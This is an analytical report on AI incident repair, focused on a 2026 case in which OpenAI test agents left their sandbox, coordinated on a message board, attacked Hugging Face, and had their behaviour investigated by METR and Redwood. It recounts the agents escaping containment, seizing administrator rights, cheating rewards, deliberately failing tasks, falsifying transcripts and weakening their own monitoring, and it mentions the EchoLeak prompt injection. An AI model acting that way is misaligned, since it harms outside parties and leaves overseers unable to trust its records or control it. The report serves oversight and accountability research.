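# After an AI incident: how frontier developers are made to fix what investigations find

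## From finding to fix: the steps and the powers involved

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes limits that people have set for it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes one from July 2026, in which some 700 AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) escaped from a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators may come from the company, an outside research group or a public agency, and they usually finish with a written account of what went wrong. Someone at the company then has to fix the problem by changing code, staffing or procedure, and ideally someone else checks whether the change works. For frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among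 them), it is often unclear who should do that checking.

### Six steps

A case that runs its full course goes through six steps:

1. *Finding*: a conclusion of an investigation about what happened or why.
2. *Recommendation*: a change that the investigator proposes and the developer may decline.
3. *Accepted corrective action*: a specific change that the developer agrees to make, to remove a cause of the incident or limit its effects.
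4. *Implementation*: the developer puts the change in place wherever the fault could recur.
5. *Verification*: a check, preferably by someone other than the developer, that the change is in place and works.
6. *Closure*: a recorded decision that the finding needs no further action, with the evidence for it.

Research on AI incidents has focused on what happens before the fix. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into definitions, taxonomies, monitoring, reporting and analysis, with no separate stage for checking that a fix works.

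Suppose a developer runs automatic monitoring over its training runs. Late on a Friday, the monitor raises an alert that an agent has reached a website outside its sandbox, the isolated computer environment meant to keep it away from other systems. Nobody acts until Monday morning.

The case can stall at any step from here on. The reviewers may record that staff missed the alert without asking why nobody was on duty. They may recommend "better alert handling", which is too vague for anyone to refuse or carry out. If they recommend an on-call engineer with authority to halt a run at any hour, management may offer a training course instead because it is cheaper. If management does agree to the on-call rota, only the largest of three teams may get one because the other two are short of people. A manager may then verify the rota by looking at a spreadsheet of names, though nobody has set off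 a test alert at three in the morning to see who responds. The finding may be closed because the quarter has ended, or stay open for years because nobody is responsible for closing it.

A spokesman could therefore say "We have fixed it" in good conscience when management approves the rota, when one of the three teams has an engineer on call, or when somebody has set off the test alert and the engineer has halted the run. The first is a plan and the second is a partial rollout; only the third gives people reason to trust the change. Official forms can be similarly ambiguous. The European Commission's template for incident reports has a field for an "end date" but doesn't define it, and Sidhu and colleagues observe that a company could enter the day it fixed the system or the day the harm ceased.

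Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak shows how little outsiders can tell about whether a fix is adequate. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot give away confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft patched it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) could reconstruct the failure only in outline from the public advisories. It argues that an investigator judging the patch would need logs of what Copilot read and produced, the model's reasoning traces, and records of its defences before and after the change. Microsoft may well have done a thorough job, but the advisories don't contain enough information to establish that.

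### What an overseer can do

An overseer is any body outside the team at fault that reviews, demands or orders changes, such as a board committee, an outside evaluator, an agency, a court or a parliament. Its powers may include, from weakest to strongest, asking, seeing evidence, publishing, requiring a reply, ordering a change, imposing a fine, and stopping a product or a training run.

A developer can refuse a bare request. A right to see evidence matters more than it may seem, because records are not kept forever. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. An investigator who arrived in the sixth week after an incident might therefore have found the records already deleted. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep full activity logs for an initial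 period, to extend that period when an investigation needs more time, and to keep a log of changes for every new version of a model.

Publishing findings can embarrass a developer into fixing a problem, but it does not always work. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the photo app FaceApp dropped a filter after critics called it racist, while a system for analysing violence at the Rikers Island jail, built by the consultancy McKinsey, stayed in use after the news organisation ProPublica exposed its problems. An overseer who can require a reply can also make the developer respond to each recommendation, either accepting it or explaining why not. New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to publish the results of audits of their AI hiring tools but not to correct the problems the audits find, and critics complain that firms can comply in form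 only.

Orders are stronger, if someone checks that they are followed. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered the app company Everalbum to delete a face-recognition model it had trained on users' photographs without proper consent, along with the underlying face data. The FTC relied on Everalbum's sworn statement that it had done so. Perez, a law professor, points out that an outsider cannot readily confirm such a deletion, because a model can be copied quickly. He also cites a dispute over app stores, in which a court issued an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something, enforceable by penalties for contempt) requiring Apple to let app makers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them, and the court held it in contempt.

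A fine alone punishes a company for what it did but doesn't require it to fix the fault, so regulators often attach an order to the fine. The FTC's case against Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, for example, ended in a $5 billion fine and a 20-year consent order.

The power to stop a product puts the most pressure on a developer to fix it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It disputed the grounds for the order, arguing that the method was narrow and already known, but it also trained a filter that blocked the method. By July 1 the government had let the models return. In June, after the Commerce Department's order, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6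 model at the government's request. The request formally rested on voluntary agreements, but OpenAI probably felt pressure to comply because the government had just forced a rival's products off the market.

The directive against Anthropic was an export-control measure, and rules written for AI offer little that could replace it. Perez surveyed forty governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when operation may resume. The gap on resuming matters most for repairs, because the restart is when an overseer can insist on seeing a fix that works.

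### Investigating and enforcing

Finding out what happened and making someone change are separate jobs, and governments often give them to separate bodies. In American civil aviation, for example, one agency investigates crashes and another regulates airlines and manufacturers. There are good reasons for the split: engineers talk more freely to someone who cannot fine their employer, and a regulator that approved a product has a stake in what the investigation concludes. The drawback is that an investigator can correctly identify a problem but have no power to get it fixed. A body that does both jobs can act on what it learns, but lawyers get involved early and people stop talking.

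AI developers often investigate their own incidents. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to investigate incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that providers of AI systems have no specific duty to report the results. An authority with the power to order a change may therefore never see the finding that would justify it.

### What incident databases show about follow-up

Evidence on how often anything follows an incident comes from two public catalogues, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Both rely mostly on news reports.

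Xiao and colleagues looked for ten kinds of response in 1,060 AIAAIC incidents from before December 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to label the incidents, and it labelled the actions correctly 87% of the time on a sample of 200 that people had labelled by hand. The responsible party made some public statement in 51% of incidents, and somebody investigated in 33.68%. Punitive consequences such as fines and bans appear in 10.75%, changes to the system's design in 10.57%, and lasting discontinuation of a product or feature in 4.43%. Government bodies led 220 of the 357 investigations and imposed most of the penalties, while companies initiated 109 of the 112 design changes, usually at their own discretion and without outside oversight. The study counts each kind of response separately, so its figures don't show how many investigations led to a redesign.

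In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined a narrower question, whether public incident reports contain traces of the duties that existing rules lay down. They used the AI Act, the EU's data-protection law (GDPR) and a voluntary risk framework from the US standards institute NIST. From 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, they kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, excluding scams, malicious misuse and pure misinformation, and coded the texts automatically by keyword. They found no evidence in 77.1% of the incidents of post-market monitoring, the continued watch on a product after release that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The GDPR applied to 219 incidents, and in 92.2% of these the record was too thin to reach a verdict either way.

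Mumtaz and colleagues found that compliance varied with who noticed the problem. Companies detected 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring, and 87.5% of these (21) counted as compliant or partly compliant with the AI Act. Journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders brought the remaining 456 to light, and the rate for those was 5.3% (24). This gap doesn't establish that internal monitoring produces good follow-up, partly because the coding scheme treated the way an incident came to light as one of its signs of monitoring, so some of the gap follows from the definition. Mumtaz and colleagues also caution that companies with good monitoring may be better run, and that failures a company catches and resolves in private seldom reach the database. Part of the sample also predates the rules, since it begins in 2020 and the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024.

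The studies appear to contradict each other on how often harmful systems are withdrawn. Mumtaz and colleagues find a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of their incidents. Perez had two language models from rival companies code the AI Incident Database independently and settled their disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand. He found that nothing stopped the system in 972 of 1,213 incidents, about 80%. Most of the difference probably comes from how a stop is defined. Perez counts one only if it interrupts harm under way, so he records a product that its maker pulls a week later as never stopped, whereas a keyword search also picks up late withdrawals. He also kept deepfakes and fabricated media in his sample, which are hard to recall.

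His breakdown of the 241 stops suggests who holds power in practice. Private institutions, typically the developer itself, made 76 of them, agencies and other executive bodies 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system made only 32. Where a stop was possible in principle but absent, legal authority was usually what was missing (506 of 632 cases). For agentic systems, the technical means were usually missing instead (30 of 35 cases), although 15 of those 30 cases involved vehicles and only six involved software agents like the ones frontier developers test. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a legal power to halt an agent may be of little use unless somebody has also built the technical means to do it.

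Even when a company responds in public, it tends not to say what it changed. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents from the same database. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports as official responses, but 97% of these did not meet the database's own definition, and many recorded the reactions of victims, legislators or other third parties. Five were proactive statements from a developer or deployer, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had begun to post racist messages within a day of its launch. The companies promised to learn and improve, but none explained what it had learnt or what it would do differently.

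Companies may have fixed more than these records show. A developer can rebuild a system without telling anyone, and a journalist who covered the failure has little reason to return to report on the repair. Mumtaz and colleagues therefore distinguish "insufficient evidence" from non-compliance, and Xiao and colleagues warn that their count may have missed undisclosed internal changes. The databases do show that the public seldom sees a repair, and people outside the company cannot tell whether an unseen repair was made at all.

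### Proposals for a better record

Most reform proposals try to fill that gap through incident reporting. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wants companies to report incidents to a national US database. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) lists Stanford's institute for human-centered AI and the Federation of American Scientists among the supporters of such a database. For incidents that cross borders, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common criteria for when a national authority should call in others, since no working criteria exist. Sidhu and colleagues propose that companies file an initial report, follow-ups and a final report under a single identifier. Their proposal comes closest to tracking a repair, because a missing final report would at least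 be easy to notice.

Perez instead starts with powers. He would require operators to be able to stop an agentic system at every point where someone could halt it, give authorities emergency power over the infrastructure it runs on, and guarantee supervisors and independent evaluators enforceable access to evidence. All these plans give much less attention to checking that a repair works than to learning of the incident or halting the system.

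It helps to compare cases by who found the fault, who chose the remedy, who checked it, and what would have happened if the developer had refused. A company that finds its own fault can also decide how much of it to describe. One that chooses its own remedy can pick a less demanding one, such as a training course instead of a night rota. A checker who sees only what the company hands over can check only the company's description of the repair. The consequences of refusal vary most. If a developer declines an outside adviser's recommendations, the adviser can complain in public. When Anthropic disputed the Commerce Department's directive, two of its models were off the market during the dispute.

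## OpenAI's repairs before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

A few days before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI fixed a security flaw in the service at the centre of it, but within two days the company's agents had regained internet access by another route. OpenAI has since published a much longer plan, paused parts of its training twice and reported a further escape. Almost everything known about these repairs comes from OpenAI, mainly from its technical report of August 26, 2026, which includes a dated table of events.

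### Warnings and repairs, May to July

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not mean to release. Agents worked on tasks in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access. They could install software through one shared service, an internal copy of JFrog's package manager Artifactory. On May 12, an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and agents gradually came to use the service as a message board. On May 26, agents used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about that time, but both continued through June.

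On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the service during ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The on-call staff traced it to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and a way to reach other systems. They advised that the evaluation could continue. Heavy agent traffic continued for another week and crashed the service late on July 4.

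The crash prompted the first substantial repair. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 5 and 6, they also removed a credential that many workloads had shared, blocked the parts of the service that agents had exploited, restricted the requests agents could send, and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service had come online, and had a new message board by that afternoon.

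Agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, ran code on dozens of its servers, and copied private code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to its own agents came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster (a group of linked computers) and read 956 stored passwords and keys. Agents running on a second internal model had also found material that earlier agents left behind in the package service, and used it to regain administrator rights there. On July 20 OpenAI and Hugging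 Face compared the stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made its part public on July 21.

### Why the July repair left the cause in place

The repair of July 5 and 6 addressed the route that agents had used to gain administrator rights. It left the sandboxes connected to a shared service that had internet access, so another unknown flaw in that service could again let agents out. OpenAI removed the service from these research workloads only after July 20.

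When OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, agents also had the same reasons as before to look for a way out. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, which may have had no legitimate solution. Agents seldom gave up on a task, and the longer they worked on one, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the message board. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

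Training had made matters worse. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did to complete them. OpenAI found afterwards that agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating, for instance by copying a hidden reference answer. Over a training run that contributed to the main model in the intrusion, agents increasingly probed the surrounding systems. Some of the agents active on July 8 had also trained during the weeks when the first message board was open. Responders could wipe the board, but this did not change what the models had learned from using it.

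Nobody was likely to notice quickly when agents got out again, either. OpenAI had automatic monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published alongside the technical report, that these monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident. It had also switched off the safeguards that customers' versions carry, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. This was reasonable, since a test with the safeguards on may understate how dangerous a model is, but it meant that the sandbox had to be much more reliable than it was. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation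 more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI had made a similar repair elsewhere. It describes pausing the internal deployment of another model, which worked for long periods and had bypassed an approval system. Before resuming the deployment, the company built evaluations from the incidents and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. This kind of monitoring would have been useful in ExploitGym too, but OpenAI's monitors did not cover that evaluation.

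One team had seen the message board and the internet access in late May, and the on-call staff saw the board again on June 27. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident, and who could have ordered a deeper repair, did not know that the board existed or understand what communication between agents meant. They treated the incident as a security engineer would treat any compromised service, by closing the hole and replacing the credentials. Had they known what was seen in May, they would have had reason to ask why agents kept looking for holes.

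OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it takes several specialist teams. This is plausible, but OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers detection, triage, investigation and outside reporting. The company seems to have lacked a rule requiring the May team or the June on-call staff to report what they saw to someone with authority over the whole research programme.

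OpenAI conceded in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "should have" in its post of the same day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reads the technical report as showing that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially no reasoning by OpenAI's employees. That omission matters most for June 27. OpenAI describes what the on-call staff advised but not why, so it is hard to judge whether new escalation rules would have changed their advice.

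### The plan of August 26

OpenAI's emergency measures went much further than the July repair. On July 20 it blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and cut most of the research sandboxes' network connections. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of models involved. On July 29 they found a checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family still running and shut it down.

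The lasting measures are in the plan of action at the end of the technical report. OpenAI divided the plan into four parts: securing research systems, monitoring, alignment training and incident response.

OpenAI designed the security measures on the assumption that any single barrier may fail. High-risk code must run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that restricts access to the real one it runs on. Two separate sets of network controls limit what the virtual machine can reach, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services around it. An agent that breaks through one barrier should meet another that doesn't have the same weakness. These measures address the design fault that the July repair did not fix.

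OpenAI wants to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools. Automatic reviewers check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get round safeguards. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and if staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the relevant activity". If both targets are met, a pause could come about an hour after the activity surfaces. On July 19, five and a half hours passed between the alert and action. Staff also now need a reason to let the activity continue, whereas on June 27 the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

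Alignment training, which is meant to make models act as their developers intend, addresses the cause most directly. OpenAI is building graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised peers, since some agents in July had taken another agent's message as permission. It also plans to set thresholds for when staff must intervene in a training run. These measures are harder to verify than a firewall, which an engineer can test by trying to get through it. A model that stops safely on a thousand impossible tasks may still misbehave on the next one.

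The incident-response part deals with the failure to pass on warnings. A new protocol is meant to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a run or let it resume.

Much of the work in OpenAI's plan was unfinished in August, although six headings in the plan read "Changes made." Several items under those headings were still in progress. OpenAI "is developing tools" for security testing, and its incident-response protocol "will" establish triggers and clarify who decides. Some controls were already in force, including the rule that high-risk code must run in a virtual machine. OpenAI gave no completion date or named owner for any item, and it did not say what evidence would show that an item was finished.

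OpenAI still published far more than the companies whose statements Richards and colleagues examined, and its plan is specific enough for an outsider to compare with later events.

### Two pauses and another escape

After the intrusion, OpenAI paused inference, the running of trained models, on research clusters wherever a model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It assessed each workload separately before letting it resume. On August 18 it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, that run restarted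 on August 28, two days after the company published a plan with many unfinished items.

The intrusion was only one reason for the pause. On August 7 OpenAI had concluded that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in its Preparedness Framework, the company's main document on dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in response to both developments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave another reason to the journalist Alex Heath, whom Mowshowitz quotes, saying that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI might therefore have slowed down for Astra even without the intrusion.

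OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either. It did say that the new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covers. OpenAI chose to take on this expense and could later choose to reduce it. Competition with rivals gives it an obvious temptation to do so once attention moves elsewhere.

The new measures had their first known real test on September 20, less than four weeks after the plan appeared. A research model in training found a configuration error and gained limited internet access from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Containment had failed again, in an area where the plan promised stricter barriers. The monitoring worked much better. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system flagged the breach within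 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the model was still running.

OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models for 11 days. During the pause, it red-teamed its research environments by having teams of its own agents try to break out. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI patched the weaknesses they had used and resumed on October 1. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes the new arrangement, in which an "offline world" for training replaces filtered internet access.

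Summing up the exercise in a statement carried by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no way online that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they did from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. The standard is reasonable for a system with several layers, but it depends on the monitors, and agents can interfere with them. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) recounts two cases, which OpenAI reported in early October, in which its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work while doing routine coding jobs.

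One flaw from the red-teaming shows that a fix may not protect users until it is released. The flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, explains that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew that the bug was a security problem. But no new version had been released, so people were still running versions with the flaw. Brotli's developers released updated versions only after OpenAI reported the danger.

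OpenAI set its own timetable for disclosures to others. On July 21 it promised a technical report "in the coming weeks", and it published one five weeks later. Its search through past activity took longer and found much more than the Hugging Face case. The Straits Times reports that by October 23 the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The table compares the main measures in the August plan with what OpenAI and news reports have disclosed since. The last column lists only publicly disclosed checks.

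| Measure | OpenAI's wording on August 26 | Later evidence | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting internet access from research systems | Under way: "is narrowing or removing outbound network access" | A model reached the internet on September 20; training resumed on October 1 with internet access barred (The Straits Times) | OpenAI, using its own agents |
| Virtual machines for high-risk code | Done, as a rule in force: "is required to execute inside isolated" sandboxes | OpenAI's test agents escaped from sandboxes; OpenAI patched the flaws (The Tribune) | OpenAI, using its own agents |
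| Automated security testing | In development: "is developing tools using its own models" | Agents tested the defences during the September pause | OpenAI; Brotli released new versions for one flaw |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning and actions | Under way: "is ramping up deployment" | Flagged the September escape within 15 minutes (Business Today) | OpenAI; METR and Redwood Research found gaps but had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times) |
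| Pausing when staff cannot rule out a serious alert | Done, as an expectation: "expected to pause the relevant activity" | A person began review three minutes after the September alert (Business Today) | OpenAI |
| Tool to halt evaluations across the company | In development: "is developing enterprise-wide tooling" | OpenAI reported improved shutdown systems before the October restart (The Tribune) | OpenAI |
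| Alignment training | Under way: "is increasing the coverage of existing techniques" | Agents weakened monitoring in October (The Pulse of NH) | OpenAI |
| Rules for escalating misaligned behaviour | In development: "is developing a framework" | No completion date found in OpenAI's August documents | No published check |

Outsiders contributed to the investigation. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, though OpenAI's lawyers had hired the company, which often keeps an expert's detailed work confidential. JFrog helped reproduce the flaws in its software and validate the patches. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined the agents' conduct for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Only JFrog's check tested a repair, and it covered flaws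 in one product.

On November 18 OpenAI published another overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, with sections on containment, internal and external deployment, and incident response and disclosure. Neither it nor the October posts are organised around the August plan, so readers have to check each promise against scattered statements to see whether OpenAI has kept it. OpenAI has not marked any item in its published plan as closed.

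### What a replay can show

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a test of the company's new monitors on recorded activity from July. The monitors would have raised an alarm about 30 minutes after agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. In August, OpenAI had already claimed that its monitors would have given more than a day's warning.

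Software engineers routinely use tests of this kind. When they fix a bug, they keep the input that triggered it and run it against every later version. If OpenAI's monitors had raised no alert during the replay, the repair would have been inadequate. Their success rules out that failure. That is useful to know, especially because no such monitors had been running on the original evaluations.

The replay is weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform in the next incident. OpenAI said in August that it had used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in July, so testing them on July's recordings partly repeats what they were tuned to catch. A fairer test would use incidents that the people tuning the monitors had never seen. It would also count false alarms, because a monitor that paged staff about everything would pass the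 replay, but staff would soon ignore it.

The replay also can't show how live agents would react if they noticed a monitor. They might hide their reasoning, change their approach or interfere with the monitor. The replay ends with the alarm, but the outcome of a real case depends on what people do next. On June 27, on-call staff received an alert, traced it to the right evaluation, saw the message board and let the work continue. OpenAI says it believes responders would have had time to interrupt the July activity. The 30-minute rule makes a better response more likely, but replaying machine logs does not test how people would respond.

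According to OpenAI's own table of events, agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8 and first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on July 11, more than 76 hours later. An alarm half an hour after the agents reached the internet would have come three days before the breach. OpenAI was presumably counting from a later event, probably an agent's escape from its sandbox on July 9. If the margin was only slightly over 30 hours, the alarm would have come late in the evening on July 9, after agents had already run code in an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was hosting. OpenAI's statement that the warning would have come "well before our models were able to access external services" would then be true of Hugging Face but not of Modal.

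Besides the replay, OpenAI's October post covers simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, adds that a second reviewer checks a random 5% of the traffic that the company's first detectors classify as harmless, which may catch behaviour the detectors don't recognise. It also notes that the replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation of it has been published. The September escape is stronger evidence than the replay because it was a live event and a person responded to it, although the account of that response also comes from OpenAI.

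### The review bodies inside OpenAI

Two standing bodies helped oversee the repairs. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses what frontier models can do and whether their safeguards are adequate, and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI describes the committee's oversight as independent. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said the review was taking place "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee".

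The technical report adds little to that. OpenAI wrote that the investigation and the remediation had been subject to review through its "established safety governance processes", and described the general duties of the two bodies. It reported no recommendation from the advisory group and no question, objection or condition from the committee. The published documents do not show whether either body pressed for a longer pause or a stricter rule, or approved what managers put before it.

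This matters most for the restart of the largest training run. OpenAI had said that it would first validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, but it did not publish criteria for passing either step. In its August plan, it also said it still had to clarify who may approve bringing a system back after a misalignment incident. The run was under way again two days later. Neither the plan nor its accompanying post names the person or body that had to approve the restart.

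## Outside evaluators at OpenAI: what invited reviewers could check

OpenAI also invited researchers from other organisations to examine parts of the Hugging Face case and some of OpenAI's own safeguards. These researchers had no legal powers. OpenAI decided what they could see and could remove confidential material from what they published. Its terms varied between engagements and largely determined whether the researchers could say anything about the repairs.

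### Six days on the Hugging Face case

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for outside investigations of such incidents and that OpenAI announced it would work with METR on one. OpenAI and METR agreed on terms on July 29. That evening, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research began a visit they expected to last two days. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

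The investigators had seven questions to answer, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the ExploitGym evaluation had contributed to the misbehaviour. It also set the period to be investigated, from June 26, when it says a model first gained administrator rights over the package service, to July 13, when the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place. Nearly all the records the investigators read came from July 7 or later. These dates excluded the message boards that agents had used in May and the week in which agents attacked OpenAI's own network.

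The agreement also excluded several subjects. The investigators could produce findings about the agents, but according to METR they did not assess whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs were effective.

Most of the data came late. For the first two visits, OpenAI searched for signs of the intrusion to select about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. This selection probably under-represents agents that saw the message board and stayed out of the attack. In their second draft, the investigators pointed out the gaps in the data. OpenAI then invited them back for August 15 and 16 and gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main board, some of which they already had. The new material corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. The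 investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a recurring word in the messages, was a stage of some project, but it was an agent's name. They published ten days later.

### What the agents had been doing

METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

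The attack grew out of the agents' mistaken belief about how OpenAI scored the test. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target. METR and Redwood found that within four hours, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the automatic scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked.

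The agents were well organised. One of them handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and others passed on parts of their assignments. Some deliberately failed their own tasks to gather information for the group. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents ran one command but made the transcript show another. The investigators found only small and obvious tests of this technique, but it still matters for OpenAI's repairs because monitors that read an agent's record of its actions rely on that record being accurate.

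The investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was an understandable precaution because the model had just attacked another company, but it kept the investigators from testing whether the model would behave the same way with different instructions or after further training.

The investigators also had far more text than three people could read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent under investigation had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent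 description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to check, it suggested that the first had overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in some of its analysis, though the investigators noticed no lies.

### Whether the investigators were independent

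METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and removed some context on how the research model was trained. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

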